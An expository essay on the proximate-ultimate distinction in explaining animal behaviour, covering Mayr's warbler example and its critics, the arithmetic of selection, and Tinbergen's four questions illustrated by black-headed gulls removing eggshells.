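# The proximate-ultimate distinction in explaining behaviour

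## Background: how a mechanism explains a behaviour, and how selection does

In biology, the proximate-ultimate distinction separates two ways of explaining why an animal behaves as it does. A proximate explanation gives the mechanisms and immediate conditions that produce a behaviour in an individual. An ultimate explanation gives the evolutionary history, usually one of selection, that made the behaviour common in a population. The zoologist Ernst Mayr gave the distinction its standard form in 1961, and two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen published a related scheme of four questions. Researchers in behaviour and ecology use the terms routinely, though Thierry (2005), in *Integrating proximate and ultimate causation*, observes that evolutionary biologists rarely do.

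A small bird in the temperate north sings, pairs and lays in spring, but not in November. One explanation is that lengthening days make its reproductive organs grow. Another is that chicks survive more often if they hatch in time for the summer's food, so over many generations the birds that bred in spring left more descendants than those that bred at other times. The ornithologist David Lack put the case in much these terms in 1954, as Caponi (2014) recounts in *Contribución a una historia de la distinción próximo-remoto*. Both explanations are true. Day length triggers breeding. The summer's food cannot be the trigger, because it does not yet exist in March, but it made responding to day length advantageous.

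Lapwings show how the signal that guides a behaviour can differ from its benefit. Immelmann (1972), in *Erörterungen zur Definition und Anwendbarkeit der Begriffe „Ultimate Factor“, „Proximate Factor“ und „Zeitgeber“*, describes a Dutch study by Klomp of these birds, which nest on the ground and do best in short vegetation, where they find food more easily and see danger sooner. When they take up territories in early spring, the vegetation is short everywhere, yet they settle only where it will still be fairly short later on. Klomp concluded that they probably go by the colour of the soil, which varies with how the land has been manured. The birds benefit from the short vegetation that goes with the colour, not from the colour itself.

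In philosophy, an explanandum is the exact fact that an explanation has to account for. The question "Why do lapwings nest there?" could be about at least two such facts. One is that a particular lapwing landed in a particular field this March. The other is that lapwings as a population habitually settle in fields of that kind. Soil colour and the bird's eyes and brain help explain why it landed there, while the fate of earlier lapwings' nests helps explain the population's habit.

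### What a mechanism explains

A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour identifies the parts involved and shows how their interactions produce it. For a bird that breeds in spring, the parts are well known. According to *Rain and seasonal breeding. An unsolved problem in physiology* (2020), an essay on a zoology blog, William Rowan, working in Canada, began the research that established day length as the main control on breeding away from the tropics. Later physiologists traced the pathway. Receptors in the brain respond to light. Once the days are long enough, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to secrete other hormones, which make the testes or ovaries grow. The growing organs release sex hormones that act on the nervous system, and the bird starts to sing and court.

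Such an account could fit everything a birdwatcher sees and still be wrong, because spring also brings warmth, insects and green leaves, and any of these might be the real trigger. A physiologist can test the account by putting lamps over an aviary in midwinter, leaving the cold and the food as they were, and checking whether the birds' reproductive organs grow. If they do, light can start the process without the other changes of spring. The physiologist can then block one of the hormones and check whether the later steps fail. A good mechanistic explanation correctly predicts the results of such interventions, including ones that never occur in nature.

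A good correlation can fall far short of identifying a mechanism, as the link between rain and breeding shows. Across much of the tropics, birds breed when the rains come, and the Australian zoologist Jock Marshall confirmed by experiment that rainfall acts as a breeding timer in the red-billed quelea, an African weaver bird. But the birds might be responding to the sight of rain, the smell of wet earth, the damp air, a drop in temperature or pressure, or the green vegetation that follows. The blog essay argued that more than eighty years after biologists had posed the problem, nobody had yet shown how rain brings about the hormonal change, and that more observational studies would not settle it. Many people could say why breeding in the rains might be advantageous, but that did not tell them which receptor to look for.

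### What selection needs

Natural selection occurs in populations and requires variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Variation means that individuals differ in some trait, which can be any feature of the organism, including its behaviour. Inheritance means that offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait. Differences in fitness mean that individuals with different forms of the trait survive or reproduce at different rates. When all three conditions hold, the more successful form makes up a larger share of each successive generation. If any one is missing, selection stops. For example, if every lapwing chose fields in the same way, there would be no better choosers to do well. Good choosing would also fail to spread if young lapwings did not tend to choose as their parents did.

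Genes are the usual route of inheritance. An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, either as a whole or at the particular gene under study. Its phenotype is the set of features it actually has, which the genotype and the environment produce together. (Genes are not the only route. Immelmann reports that the lapwings' choice of fields apparently rests on tradition.)

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of organisms with a given trait, compared with those without it. It concerns how organisms of that kind do on average, so a bird killed by a falling branch in its first week was no less fit than its luckier siblings. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of how biologists measure fitness by counting. Most sea-living sticklebacks have bony armour plates, which freshwater populations have repeatedly lost. Researchers bred fish with two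 versions of a gene that affects the plates, released the offspring into four freshwater ponds, and recorded genotypes among the juveniles and again among the adults. Fish with two copies of the full-armour version made up 55% of the juveniles but only 21% of the adults. Fish with one copy of each version went from 23% to 53%. The full-armour genotype therefore survived at about a sixth of the rate of the mixed one. This measures survival, which is one component of fitness, and the researchers could have measured it without knowing what was killing the fish.

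### Ninety-four generations

The arithmetic is simplest for organisms that reproduce asexually, so that every offspring has its parent's genotype. Suppose a large population contains two types, A and B, and that A leaves 1.05 offspring for every one that B leaves. Let p be the share of the population that is A. The odds of A are then p/(1 − p), the number of As for each B. Each generation multiplies the As by 1.05 relative to the Bs, so it multiplies the odds by 1.05 as well, and after t generations

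odds of A = p₀/(1 − p₀) × 1.05ᵗ

where p₀ is the share at the start. If A begins at 1%, its odds are 1 to 99. It reaches half the population when the odds are 1 to 1, which requires 1.05ᵗ = 99. Taking logarithms, t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 = 4.595 / 0.0488, or about 94 generations.

| Generation | Share of type A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 75 | 28.2% |
| 94 | 49.8% |
| 125 | 81.8% |
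| 188 | 99.0% |

Although A's advantage is constant, its share of the population grows slowly at first and then faster. A gains about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first generation and 1.2 points per generation near the halfway mark. The rise from 1% to 10% takes more than half of the 94 generations. A smaller advantage can also spread A this far, but with an edge of 1% instead of 5%, the full rise takes about 462 generations, which is thousands of years for elephants and weeks for many bacteria.

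The numbers of offspring left by A and B affect A's share of the population only through their ratio. If A leaves 1.05 offspring and B leaves 1, the population grows slowly. If A leaves 0.84 and B leaves 0.8, the population collapses. A's share rises along the same curve in both cases because the ratio is 1.05 in both.

No quantity in this calculation represents anything inside the organism. The 1.05 might come from sharper eyes, a thicker shell, a better-timed breeding season or a preference for the right colour of soil. Two species with no internal mechanisms in common could match every line of the table. The table doesn't show how an A leaves more offspring, so anyone who wanted to know would have to study As.

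The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives an estimate of fitness from real data. LibreTexts describes a macaque carrying a laboratory virus related to HIV. The animal began treatment with an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. The amount of virus in its blood fell at first, then recovered as a drug-resistant mutant spread, and by week 16 the mutant made up about 65% of the virus. The textbook assumes an effective population of 150,000 viruses, a generation of about a day, and a single mutant at the start of treatment. On those assumptions, the mutant's odds rose from about 1 in 150,000 to 65 in 35 over 28 generations. That is a factor of roughly 280,000, or about 1.56 per generation, which is a 56% advantage. The estimate doesn't require knowing how the mutant evades the drug, which acts on a viral enzyme, but it depends heavily on the assumed starting point and generation time.

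### Traits that selection did not build

The calculation treats averages as certainties, which is reasonable for large numbers of individuals but badly wrong for small ones. A lone A leaves 1.05 offspring on average, but it may leave four or none. If family sizes vary at random around the average (a Poisson distribution), a lone A has a 35% chance of leaving no offspring, only slightly less than the 37% for a lone B. About nine in ten such new variants eventually disappear despite being fitter. Genetic drift is this kind of chance change in the frequency of genetic variants from one generation to the next. It can eliminate a useful variant or, in a small population, make a useless one common.

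So a trait can be common without ever having been useful. Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it is common because selection favoured some effect it had. This definition concerns only how the trait became common, so an adaptation may no longer be useful. Huxley (1916), in *Bird-watching and Biological Science*, gives the example of the ringed plover, which usually nests on the seashore and lays its eggs among the stones. Some ringed plovers breed on inland heaths but still pave their nests with small stones. Huxley took this to be a habit inherited from a setting where it was useful.

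A by-product is a trait that exists as a side effect of other traits and was not itself selected for. In Thierry's example, some females in various mammal species show signs of oestrus, the state of sexual receptivity, while already pregnant. Biologists have proposed that this conceals ovulation, attracts males, or protects the infant by deceiving males about paternity. Thierry thinks it may be an accidental effect of the hormones that regulate pregnancy. On that view, oestrus during pregnancy has no advantage, and the correct evolutionary explanation is selection on the hormonal system that produces it.

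These cases are why an ultimate explanation is defined as "usually" a history of selection. Caponi argues that drift, mutation and migration between populations are ultimate causes as much as selection is, and that nearly all the biologists who shaped the distinction wrote as though selection were the only one.

### The terms before 1961

The distinction is older than the terms "proximate" and "ultimate". Caponi finds a clear version of it in the Oxford zoologist Edward Poulton's 1908 reply to the botanist John Farmer. Farmer had complained that biologists explained structures by their usefulness and so stopped inquiring where inquiry should start. For instance, plants grow a layer of cork over a wound. Farmer granted that the cork keeps water in and parasites out, but denied that this explained why it forms. Poulton replied that the advantage would explain why plants had come to have this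 capacity. He added that how a plant makes the layer was a further question, which the advantage made more interesting to pursue. He called the two questions "why" and "how".

Julian Huxley, later one of the architects of modern evolutionary theory, came closer to the present terms in the 1916 essay. He wrote about courtship in birds, especially the great crested grebe, whose pairs face each other on the water and shake their heads. Huxley gave three explanations for this behaviour. An evolutionist would say that selection had developed the action for the good of the race, a physiologist that the sex glands stimulate the nervous system, and a psychologist that the bird enjoys it. Huxley wrote that all of them are right "in their degree", and that many of biology's barren disputes come from failing to separate "ultimate cause, immediate cause, and mere necessary machinery". Later writers use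 two labels rather than three, and Huxley did not match his labels to the three answers, though the evolutionist's is plainly the ultimate one. Bock (2017), in *Dual Causality and the Autonomy of Biology*, credits Huxley with drawing the distinction first. Poulton's reply to Farmer makes that hard to accept, though Huxley does seem to have been early in contrasting "ultimate" with "immediate".

John Baker, another Oxford zoologist, introduced the terms "proximate" and "ultimate" in a 1938 chapter on the evolution of breeding seasons. Baker had led an expedition to the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, to find out what controls the timing of reproduction in a place with almost no seasons. In the most striking case, all the adult females of a small insect-eating bat became pregnant once a year, around the beginning of September, although they spent their days in a dark cave of nearly constant temperature.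 The expedition never found the cue that timed their breeding.

Accounts differ on how much Baker meant by "proximate" and "ultimate". Thierry says that Baker mentions the words only in passing, without trying to define them. Immelmann credits Baker with a definite contrast, as does Ricklefs (2000) in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*. On their reading, ultimate factors, such as food or predators, affect survival and breeding success and so fixed the breeding season through selection, while proximate factors are the cues that start an individual breeding. The two accounts are compatible, since a writer can use a pair of words consistently without defining them. But Baker's contrast was narrower than the modern one. It concerned the timing of reproduction, and both kinds of factor were features of the environment. Baker's proximate factors did not include the hormones and nerves that connect a cue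 to a behaviour, which are now part of any proximate explanation.

In 1954 the ornithologist J. M. Cullen extended the terms to the timing of any adaptive behaviour, and Lack used them in a widely read book on animal numbers. Mayr adopted them from there. In a later note, *Proximate and Ultimate Causations* (1993), he suggested that "ultimate" came from natural theology, the study of nature as evidence of God, where it had originally meant "caused by God". According to Mayr, Baker and Lack meant only that the cause was evolutionary.

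## Mayr's definition of proximate and ultimate causes

Mayr set out the distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, an article that appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1961 and grew out of a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had worked on bird migration in the 1920s, and his example was a migrating bird. Why, he asked, did the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire start flying south on the night of 25 August? He listed four "equally legitimate" causes:

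1. An ecological cause. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it tried to spend the winter in New Hampshire.
2. A genetic cause. In the course of its species' evolution, the warbler acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals from the environment. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays all year.
3. An intrinsic physiological cause. The warbler responds to shortening days, and is ready to migrate once the hours of daylight fall below a certain level.
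4. An extrinsic physiological cause. On 25 August a mass of cold air passed over with northerly winds, and the bird, already in a state of readiness, took off.

Mayr called the shortening days, the drop in temperature and the bird's physiological condition the proximate causes of the migration. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition the ultimate causes. He wrote that ultimate causes "have a history" and that natural selection has built them into the system over many thousands of generations. He thought that almost every biological phenomenon has causes of both kinds, and that a complete understanding requires both.

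Mayr's question "What is the cause of bird migration?" is about a habit of a species, while his question about 25 August is about the date of one bird's flight. He moved from the first to the second as if it were just a more specific form of the same question. The cold air explains only the date of the flight, and winter starvation can help explain only why the species migrates.

Bock, who defends the distinction, thinks the warbler was a poor example because few philosophers know how many factors start an autumn migration. A bird must also finish its annual moult and put on fat, for instance. Most northern migrants leave well before food runs short, and some go in midsummer, straight after breeding. These midsummer departures support Mayr's case. If birds leave while insects are still plentiful, hunger doesn't trigger their departure, and the winter shortage can have influenced it only through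 selection on earlier birds.

### Three criteria for one distinction

Mayr's article distinguishes the two kinds of cause in at least three ways. Functional biologists, who study proximate causes, ask "How?", while evolutionary biologists, who study ultimate causes, ask "Why?". Proximate causes are immediate, while ultimate causes have a history. Proximate causes are part of the decoding of the genetic program in an individual's DNA, while ultimate causes change such programs from generation to generation. Mayr treated these distinctions as interchangeable, but they don't always give the same result when applied to his own four causes.

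| Cause | What it answers | When it acts | Relation to the genetic program | Mayr's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter food shortage | What the bird gains by leaving | Every winter, past and future | Past shortages helped to change it | Ultimate |
| Genetic constitution | How the bird is able to respond | Throughout the bird's life | It is the program | Ultimate |
| Shortening days | How the bird becomes ready | Over the preceding weeks | Part of running it | Proximate |
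| Cold air | How the flight begins | That day | Part of running it | Proximate |

The words "how" and "why" are the weakest guide to whether somebody wants a proximate or an ultimate explanation. Mayr's question about the warbler begins with "why", but "because the temperature dropped" is a good answer to it, and that is a proximate cause. Scholl and Pigliucci (2014) point out in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology* that it is equally natural to ask how the mechanisms of bird migration evolved. Mayr did, however, describe a real difference between two styles of research. A functional biologist isolates a part of an organism, holds everything else constant and experiments, whereas an evolutionary biologist reconstructs how organisms came to have the features they have.

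The contrast between immediate and historical causes fits the day length and the cold air, but not the two causes that Mayr called ultimate. The bird's genetic constitution is inside it on 25 August, just as its hormones are, and without it neither short days nor cold air would send the bird south. The winter food shortage recurs every year, but in August the next one has not yet happened, so only earlier shortages could have mattered, through their effects on other birds. Brown (2020) makes this correction when retelling the example in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, where the ultimate cause is the historical lack of food and its selective effect on ancestral warblers.

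Dates would be a poor criterion even after that repair. A warbler that hatched three summers ago developed its brain and glands then, and that development is a proximate cause of its migration this August. Selection on the population continued last winter, so a proximate cause can be older than an episode of the selection that keeps migration common. Scholl and Pigliucci conclude that Mayr meant to separate kinds of process, not past from present. However, Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, takes the contrast between immediate and historical causes to be the one Mayr emphasised.

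The third criterion works better. Mayr wrote that functional biology deals with decoding the information in a fertilised egg's DNA, and evolutionary biology with the history of these codes and "the laws that control the changes" in them. Decoding here covers everything from the embryo's growth to the adult's response to a cold night, so day length and cold air are proximate causes. Past food shortages are ultimate causes because they affected which programs the next generation inherited.

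Only the genetic constitution still doesn't fit, because it is the program itself rather than the decoding or changing of the program. Its operation in the bird is proximate, while the process that made it common is ultimate. Mayr could list it as an ultimate cause only because he included its history in the wording, describing it as something the warbler had acquired in the course of evolution.

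Even the distinction's defenders disagree about how to resolve this ambiguity. Bock defines ultimate causes as all the inherited information in an organism that serves as instructions for producing its features, including what it has learned from others. On that definition the warbler's genes are an ultimate cause and winter starvation is not, because a shortage of insects isn't information in the bird. Mayr wrote in 1993 that ultimate causation is whatever is responsible for shaping the genetic program, which makes the program an effect of ultimate causes. Mayr's version is preferable because Bock's applies the term "ultimate" to something inside a single animal that a geneticist could alter before it hatched, and leaves selection without a name.

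Bock is more persuasive about the screech owl, which he describes as an unstated comparison in Mayr's example. The owl lives through the same shortening days and cold night as the migrating bird, so neither explains why only one of them leaves. The difference must lie in what they inherited. Bock doubts that anyone can separate the ultimate from the proximate causes of a feature by examining one kind of organism alone, and Mayr gave no method for doing so.

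### "How come?" and "what for?"

Mayr knew that "why" can mean "how come?", which asks for a history, or "what for?", which asks for a purpose. He thought it obvious that evolutionary biologists mean "how come?". Yet his ecological cause, that the warbler would starve if it stayed, answers "what for?". It gives a reason for leaving, like one we might give for a person's decision to emigrate. It becomes a historical explanation only if we add that selection among ancestral birds favoured those that left in time.

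That claim can be wrong or incomplete even when the reason is a good one. Ramsey and Aaby (2022), in *The proximate-ultimate distinction and the active role of the organism in evolution*, note that the New World warblers are a tropical family that probably originated in Central America. They think the warblers are best regarded as tropical birds that fly north to nest, where there are fewer predators and a seasonal glut of insects, rather than as northern birds that flee the winter. If so, the danger of starving helps explain why the birds return south, but the advantages of northern nesting explain why they first flew north. Someone who asked only "what for?" would accept "to avoid starving" under either history.

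Many biologists nevertheless use "ultimate" for the "what for?" question. Gardner defends that usage in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013), and objects that under a literal reading of Mayr, random drift counts as an ultimate explanation. Drift should count, because chance is the true answer to "how come?" when drift made a behaviour common.

Mayr believed that separating the two kinds of cause would have prevented many heated arguments, and he took an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb replied with Gudernatsch's finding that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow at any time, even in the youngest ones, which cannot live on land. Loeb evidently thought this counted against the older explanation. In Mayr's view, the earlier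 writers were describing an ultimate cause and Loeb a proximate one.

Mayr was right about most of the dispute. The feeding experiment shows that something in the thyroid can start leg growth, but it doesn't explain why the legs of undisturbed tadpoles appear in time for life on land. A history in which frogs with badly timed leg growth left fewer offspring might explain that. But Loeb's evidence does refute the claim, which an earlier writer could have meant, that the approach of life on land makes the legs grow in each tadpole. The dispute was needless only if "adaptation" already meant a history of selection.

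### Goals without foresight

Mayr had made "how come?" the evolutionist's question, but he still had to explain why animals seem to pursue goals, as a warbler does when it flies south. Explanations by goals were distrusted because they appeared to let a future state cause a present one. Some earlier thinkers had credited living things with a special vital force, which Mayr dismissed as replacing one unknown with another.

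Mayr took his solution from computing, where a programmed machine can act purposefully without foresight. He argued that an animal acts purposefully in the same sense, and that its DNA contains the program for its "behavior computer". He proposed to restrict the word "teleonomic", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had coined in 1958, to systems that operate on the basis of a program. He wrote that an individual's behaviour is purposive in this sense but that natural selection, which has no program or goals, "is definitely not".

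Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the mature version of this account, which Mayr published in 1992. A teleonomic process stops at an endpoint, such as a salmon's arrival in the stream where it hatched. An evolved program encodes the endpoint and guides the process towards it. Since the program exists before the process starts, the cause precedes its effect in the ordinary way.

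Such programs can leave much to experience. In 1961 Mayr compared cowbirds with geese. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, but once independent it seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling will accept as its parent the first moving object it can follow. The cowbird inherits a definite template of its own species, whereas the gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire one.

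Teleonomy is therefore a theory about proximate causes, even though goals sound more like evolutionary advantages. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which the goal and the advantage differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Constant light is the goal, in the sense that the animals respond to light and experimenters can steer them with lamps. The evolutionary advantage is probably something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, the lapwings respond to the colour of the soil but benefit from short vegetation.

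The weak point in Mayr's account is the program. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Okasha finds a deeper problem. The genome reacts to its surroundings, and which genes are active often depends on environmental triggers, so the idea that the genome stores instructions and starts the process itself is at best a metaphor. Okasha would rather explain goal-directed behaviour by an inner state that represents the endpoint, if biologists can find one in all the relevant cases.

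This matters for the larger distinction because Mayr's best criterion, the contrast between decoding and changing, uses the same metaphor. The criterion can work without the metaphor, because it requires only that offspring inherit something and that what this inheritance does during a life differs from how it becomes more or less common over generations. The inheritance doesn't have to be genetic, as the lapwings' apparently traditional choice of fields shows.

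### What Mayr wanted the distinction for

The warbler takes up less than a page of the 1961 article. In much of the rest, Mayr argues that explanation in biology differs from explanation in physics. He held that natural selection explains a great deal but predicts very little, contrary to the philosopher Mario Bunge's view that a theory can predict to the extent that it can explain. Mayr wrote that nobody looking at Permian reptiles would have guessed that one of their least distinguished branches would give rise to the mammals.

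Mayr also found unpredictability on a small scale, in experiments that put two species of flour beetle together in sifted flour. One species always displaced the other. *Tribolium castaneum* won when it was hot and humid, and *Tribolium confusum* won when it was cool and dry. In between, the outcome varied. At 29°C and 70% humidity, *castaneum* won 55 trials and *confusum* won 11, and the experimenters could not predict the winner of a given trial. Mayr insisted that such results have causes. He attributed the unpredictability of biology to random events such as mutation, the uniqueness of every organism and population, the complexity of living systems, and the new properties that appear when parts combine.

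The philosopher Conley argued in 2020, on the basis of this wider argument, that Mayr drew the distinction to show that evolutionary biology cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry, or to other parts of biology. Molecular biology was growing rapidly in 1961, and Brown describes Mayr's article as an attempt to mark out a domain for evolutionary biology. Mayr's two kinds of cause support two legitimate ways of speaking about purpose, one for behaviour that a program guides and the other for features that selection has adapted. Conley rejects the common belief that Mayr also meant to bar proximate causes from evolutionary explanations. Physiological facts can contribute to evolutionary biology even if physiology cannot replace it. As Conley reads him, Mayr left room for contributions from proximate causes, chance, and causes that are neither proximate nor ultimate.

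The 1961 text supports Conley. When Mayr explained why the results of selection are hard to predict, he named mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes in reproduction) and "developmental homeostasis", the tendency of development to reach its normal result despite disturbances. He wrote that all of these contribute to a population's response to selection. Developmental homeostasis operates within individuals, so it is proximate by Mayr's own criteria, yet he described it as affecting the course of evolution.

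Mayr's later writing fits Conley's reading less well. In a 1984 article that Scholl and Pigliucci quote, he said that critics who wanted Darwinians to explain development were unaware of the difference between proximate and ultimate causation. Scholl and Pigliucci date this use of the distinction to the 1980s. One can therefore accept Mayr's 1961 definition without accepting his later use of it.

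### Francis's objection and Mayr's reply

In 1990 Richard Francis argued that ultimate explanations are not about causes in any sense that resembles the proximate kind. If ultimate causes were the historical processes that shaped an organism's genome, Francis reasoned, biologists would look for them in the history of its lineage. Instead, they usually analyse what a trait does for the organism. This analysis might show that migration saves a warbler from starving, but it wouldn't identify anything that made the warbler migrate or made migration common.

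In a two-page reply in 1993, Mayr attributed the attack to Francis's hostility to sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, whose practitioners had mostly adopted the distinction. His answer on terminology was better. Francis had proposed replacing "proximate" and "ultimate" with "ontogenetic" and "phylogenetic", which refer to the development of an individual and the history of a lineage. Mayr pointed out that the kidney's excretion of urea has proximate causes but is not an event in development.

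Mayr replied that Francis had overlooked his technical definition of "ultimate" as whatever shapes the genetic program. He rejected Francis's claim that ultimate explanations are functional explanations, and added that the word "functional" is confusing because it can mean both how an organ works and what it is good for. He also said that he had replaced "ultimate" with "evolutionary" in most of his recent papers.

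Mayr's reply succeeds as a defence of the definition. If birds that left too late starved more often than others, their deaths affected which inherited tendencies became common, so those deaths were causes in the ordinary sense. Ariew disagrees in part. Scholl and Pigliucci report that he treats population-level explanations as statistical, not causal. But Francis was also describing what biologists do, and defending the definition doesn't address that. Someone who finds that a behaviour is useful today and claims to have found its ultimate cause has not yet studied any change in a genotype. Mayr's own ecological cause, as he worded it in 1961, has the same fault.

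### The definition restated

Ramsey and Aaby propose repairing the definition by treating the distinction as one between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring. The electrician who connected the button to the bell is a structuring cause, because the wiring is why pressing the button makes the bell ring. Likewise, the cold air triggered the warbler's flight, and selection helped to produce birds in which cold air has that effect. Both are causes, which answers Francis's complaint. But this contrast alone doesn't separate causes in individuals from causes in populations. For example, a gosling's attachment to its parent structures its later behaviour, but the attachment forms within the gosling's own lifetime and is a proximate cause.

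The most defensible version keeps Mayr's third criterion and drops the computer program. The proximate causes of a behaviour are the events and conditions in an individual's life, from the fertilised egg onwards, that lead it to behave that way. The ultimate causes are the processes in a population that, over generations, made the inherited basis of the behaviour common or kept it common. Mayr's wording omits the processes that keep it common, because it mentions only changes to the program. If each winter kills the few warblers that fail to leave, the population may stay the same for thousands of years partly because of those deaths.

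By this definition, the shortening days and the cold air are proximate causes of the warbler's departure, as Mayr said. The bird's genetic constitution is also a proximate cause, although Mayr listed it as an ultimate one, and the selection that made it common is the ultimate cause. Past winters are ultimate causes to the extent that they contributed to that selection. The coming winter is not a cause of this departure, though it may affect which warblers survive to leave the following August.

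## Tinbergen's four questions and how they relate to Mayr's two

Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist working at Oxford, studied gulls for much of his career. He published his own scheme for explaining behaviour two years after Mayr's article, in an essay for the sixtieth birthday of his friend Konrad Lorenz, with whom he had helped to found ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of Ethology*, divided the subject into four problems:

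- Causation: which stimuli and which internal machinery make the animal behave this way?
- Survival value: how does the behaviour help the animal to survive and reproduce?
- Ontogeny: how does that machinery develop in the individual?
- Evolution: how did the behaviour arise and change over the history of the species and its ancestors?

Tinbergen credited causation, survival value and evolution to Julian Huxley, who had called them the three major problems of biology. This list differs from the three explanations of courtship in Huxley's 1916 essay. It omits the psychologist's answer and splits the evolutionist's into survival value (what the behaviour is good for) and evolution (its history).

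Tinbergen added ontogeny. Konner (2021) notes that neither Huxley nor Mayr had a separate heading for it, though Mayr always stressed interactions in development, as his cowbirds and goslings show. The study of causation examines how an animal's existing machinery works. A physiologist could trace every nerve a gosling uses to follow its parent and still not know why it follows this particular goose, because that depends on what it met after hatching. Development was also a sensitive subject among ethologists. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had attacked Lorenz for calling behaviour innate without studying how it develops, and Tinbergen came to accept much of the criticism.

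Tinbergen, who had just studied survival value by experiment, wanted ethologists to give all four problems equal attention. According to Taborsky, in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, they worked mainly on causation and to some extent on development, and most biologists doubted that anyone could study survival value by serious experiment.

### Why gulls carry away their eggshells

Black-headed gulls nest on the ground. Within a few hours of a chick's hatching, a parent flies off with the empty shell and drops it some distance away. Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, a short essay on the habit, points out that the trip is risky because it leaves the brood uncovered for up to ten seconds, long enough for a crow to take a chick.

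Removing the shell might bring a benefit that outweighs this risk, and *Eggshell Removal in Shorebirds* (Molly and Jennifer, 2006), a student website, lists five that Tinbergen considered. An empty shell left in the nest might injure the chicks with its sharp edges, or slip over an unhatched egg and trap the chick inside. It might also get in the way when the parent sits on the brood, harbour bacteria, or attract a predator with its white lining.

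Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) tested the idea about predators in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L.* They worked among the sand dunes at Ravenglass, on the coast of north-west England. The counts are in the captions of the University of Oxford's silent film about the work, *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull, Colour Silent Print, Tinbergen*.

The researchers first tested whether camouflage protects the eggs. They laid out 82 eggs in the natural blotched khaki and 82 white ones. Carrion crows, herring gulls and other black-headed gulls took 14 of the natural eggs (17%) and 41 of the white ones (50%). Next, the researchers put natural eggs under a few straws, half of them with an empty shell about 10 cm away. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell nearby and 13 of those without. The Stanford essay adds that the eggs near empty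 shells had slightly better cover, so the difference in straw cannot explain the result.

Finally, the researchers varied the distance between egg and shell. Predators took 63 eggs when the shell was 15 cm away, 48 at 100 cm and 32 at 200 cm. Molly and Jennifer report these losses as 42%, 32% and 21%, which implies about 150 eggs at each distance. Moving the shell from 15 cm to 200 cm away therefore halved the losses.

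These experiments measure current utility, the effect a trait has on survival and reproduction now, so the counts would have been the same however long gulls had been removing eggshells. They measure only part of current utility. The stickleback researchers compared the survival of fish with different genotypes, but nobody at Ravenglass compared gulls that removed shells with gulls that left them. The eggs had no parents to defend them, and the tests did not count chicks lost while a parent was away dropping a shell. In 1963 Tinbergen wrote that "the ultimate test of survival value is survival itself", described what a strict test would require, and conceded that much of the experimental evidence came from situations unlike the natural one.

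The current utility of a behaviour can also differ between species. Molly and Jennifer describe an experiment by Todd Arnold on American coots, which lose very few chicks to predators, mostly to ones that hunt by smell. Arnold put caps of shell over half the eggs, and about as many of these hatched as of the uncapped eggs, so preventing chicks from being trapped doesn't seem to be the benefit of removing shells either. In mountain plovers, as in the gulls, the benefit seems to be camouflage. When Tex Sordahl placed shells up to three metres from their nests, the adults carried them further away, though a shell at that distance can neither cut a chick nor trap one. But some birds that nest in holes also remove their shells, and camouflage can hardly be the benefit for them.

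#### What makes a gull pick up a shell

To study causation, Tinbergen and colleagues placed objects of various colours, shapes and sizes near nests and recorded which ones the gulls carried away. The gulls removed khaki and white objects most often and green ones least. They also responded to shape, removing real shells more readily than small rings of the same colour. They responded less the further an object lay from the nest, and very large rings frightened them.

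A gull also has to avoid throwing out its eggs, and the film describes how it does this. Gulls roll stray eggs back into the nest. They did the same with blown eggs, which are intact but empty, and with broken shells that the researchers had filled with plaster. The cue for removal is a thin edge rather than a missing top. When the researchers gave a gull a blown egg with a flange of shell glued to it, it hesitated between rolling the egg in and carrying it off. The other cue is weight. When a broken shell contained a piece of lead as heavy as a chick, gulls nibbled the shell but never removed it. This response to weight stops a parent from carrying off a chick that is still half in its shell.

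This is a fairly shallow proximate explanation, because it identifies the cues but not the nerves or hormones involved. Still, nobody could have worked it out from the predator counts.

#### Development and evolution

Gulls breeding for the first time remove shells that an experimenter places in their nests, even before they have laid an egg. This supports the conclusion that a gull needs no experience of its own eggs hatching to remove shells. The Stanford University essay goes further and concludes that the act is probably programmed into their genes, but the gulls could have learned from being chicks in a nest, or perhaps from visiting a colony. Experience does alter the details of the behaviour. In a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs responded more strongly to black dummy shells than other gulls did.

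Biologists have to infer the evolutionary history of the habit by comparing species. In *On Adaptive Radiation in Gulls (Tribe Larini)*, Tinbergen's key comparison is with the kittiwake, a gull that nests on narrow cliff ledges and does not remove its eggshells. Predators rarely reach the ledges, and kittiwake chicks are a plain silvery grey. Most other gulls have camouflaged broods and carry their shells away. Because most gulls live on coasts or inland and the kittiwake lives on the open ocean, Tinbergen thought its peculiarities were almost certainly recent, which would mean that its ancestors removed shells and later lost the habit.

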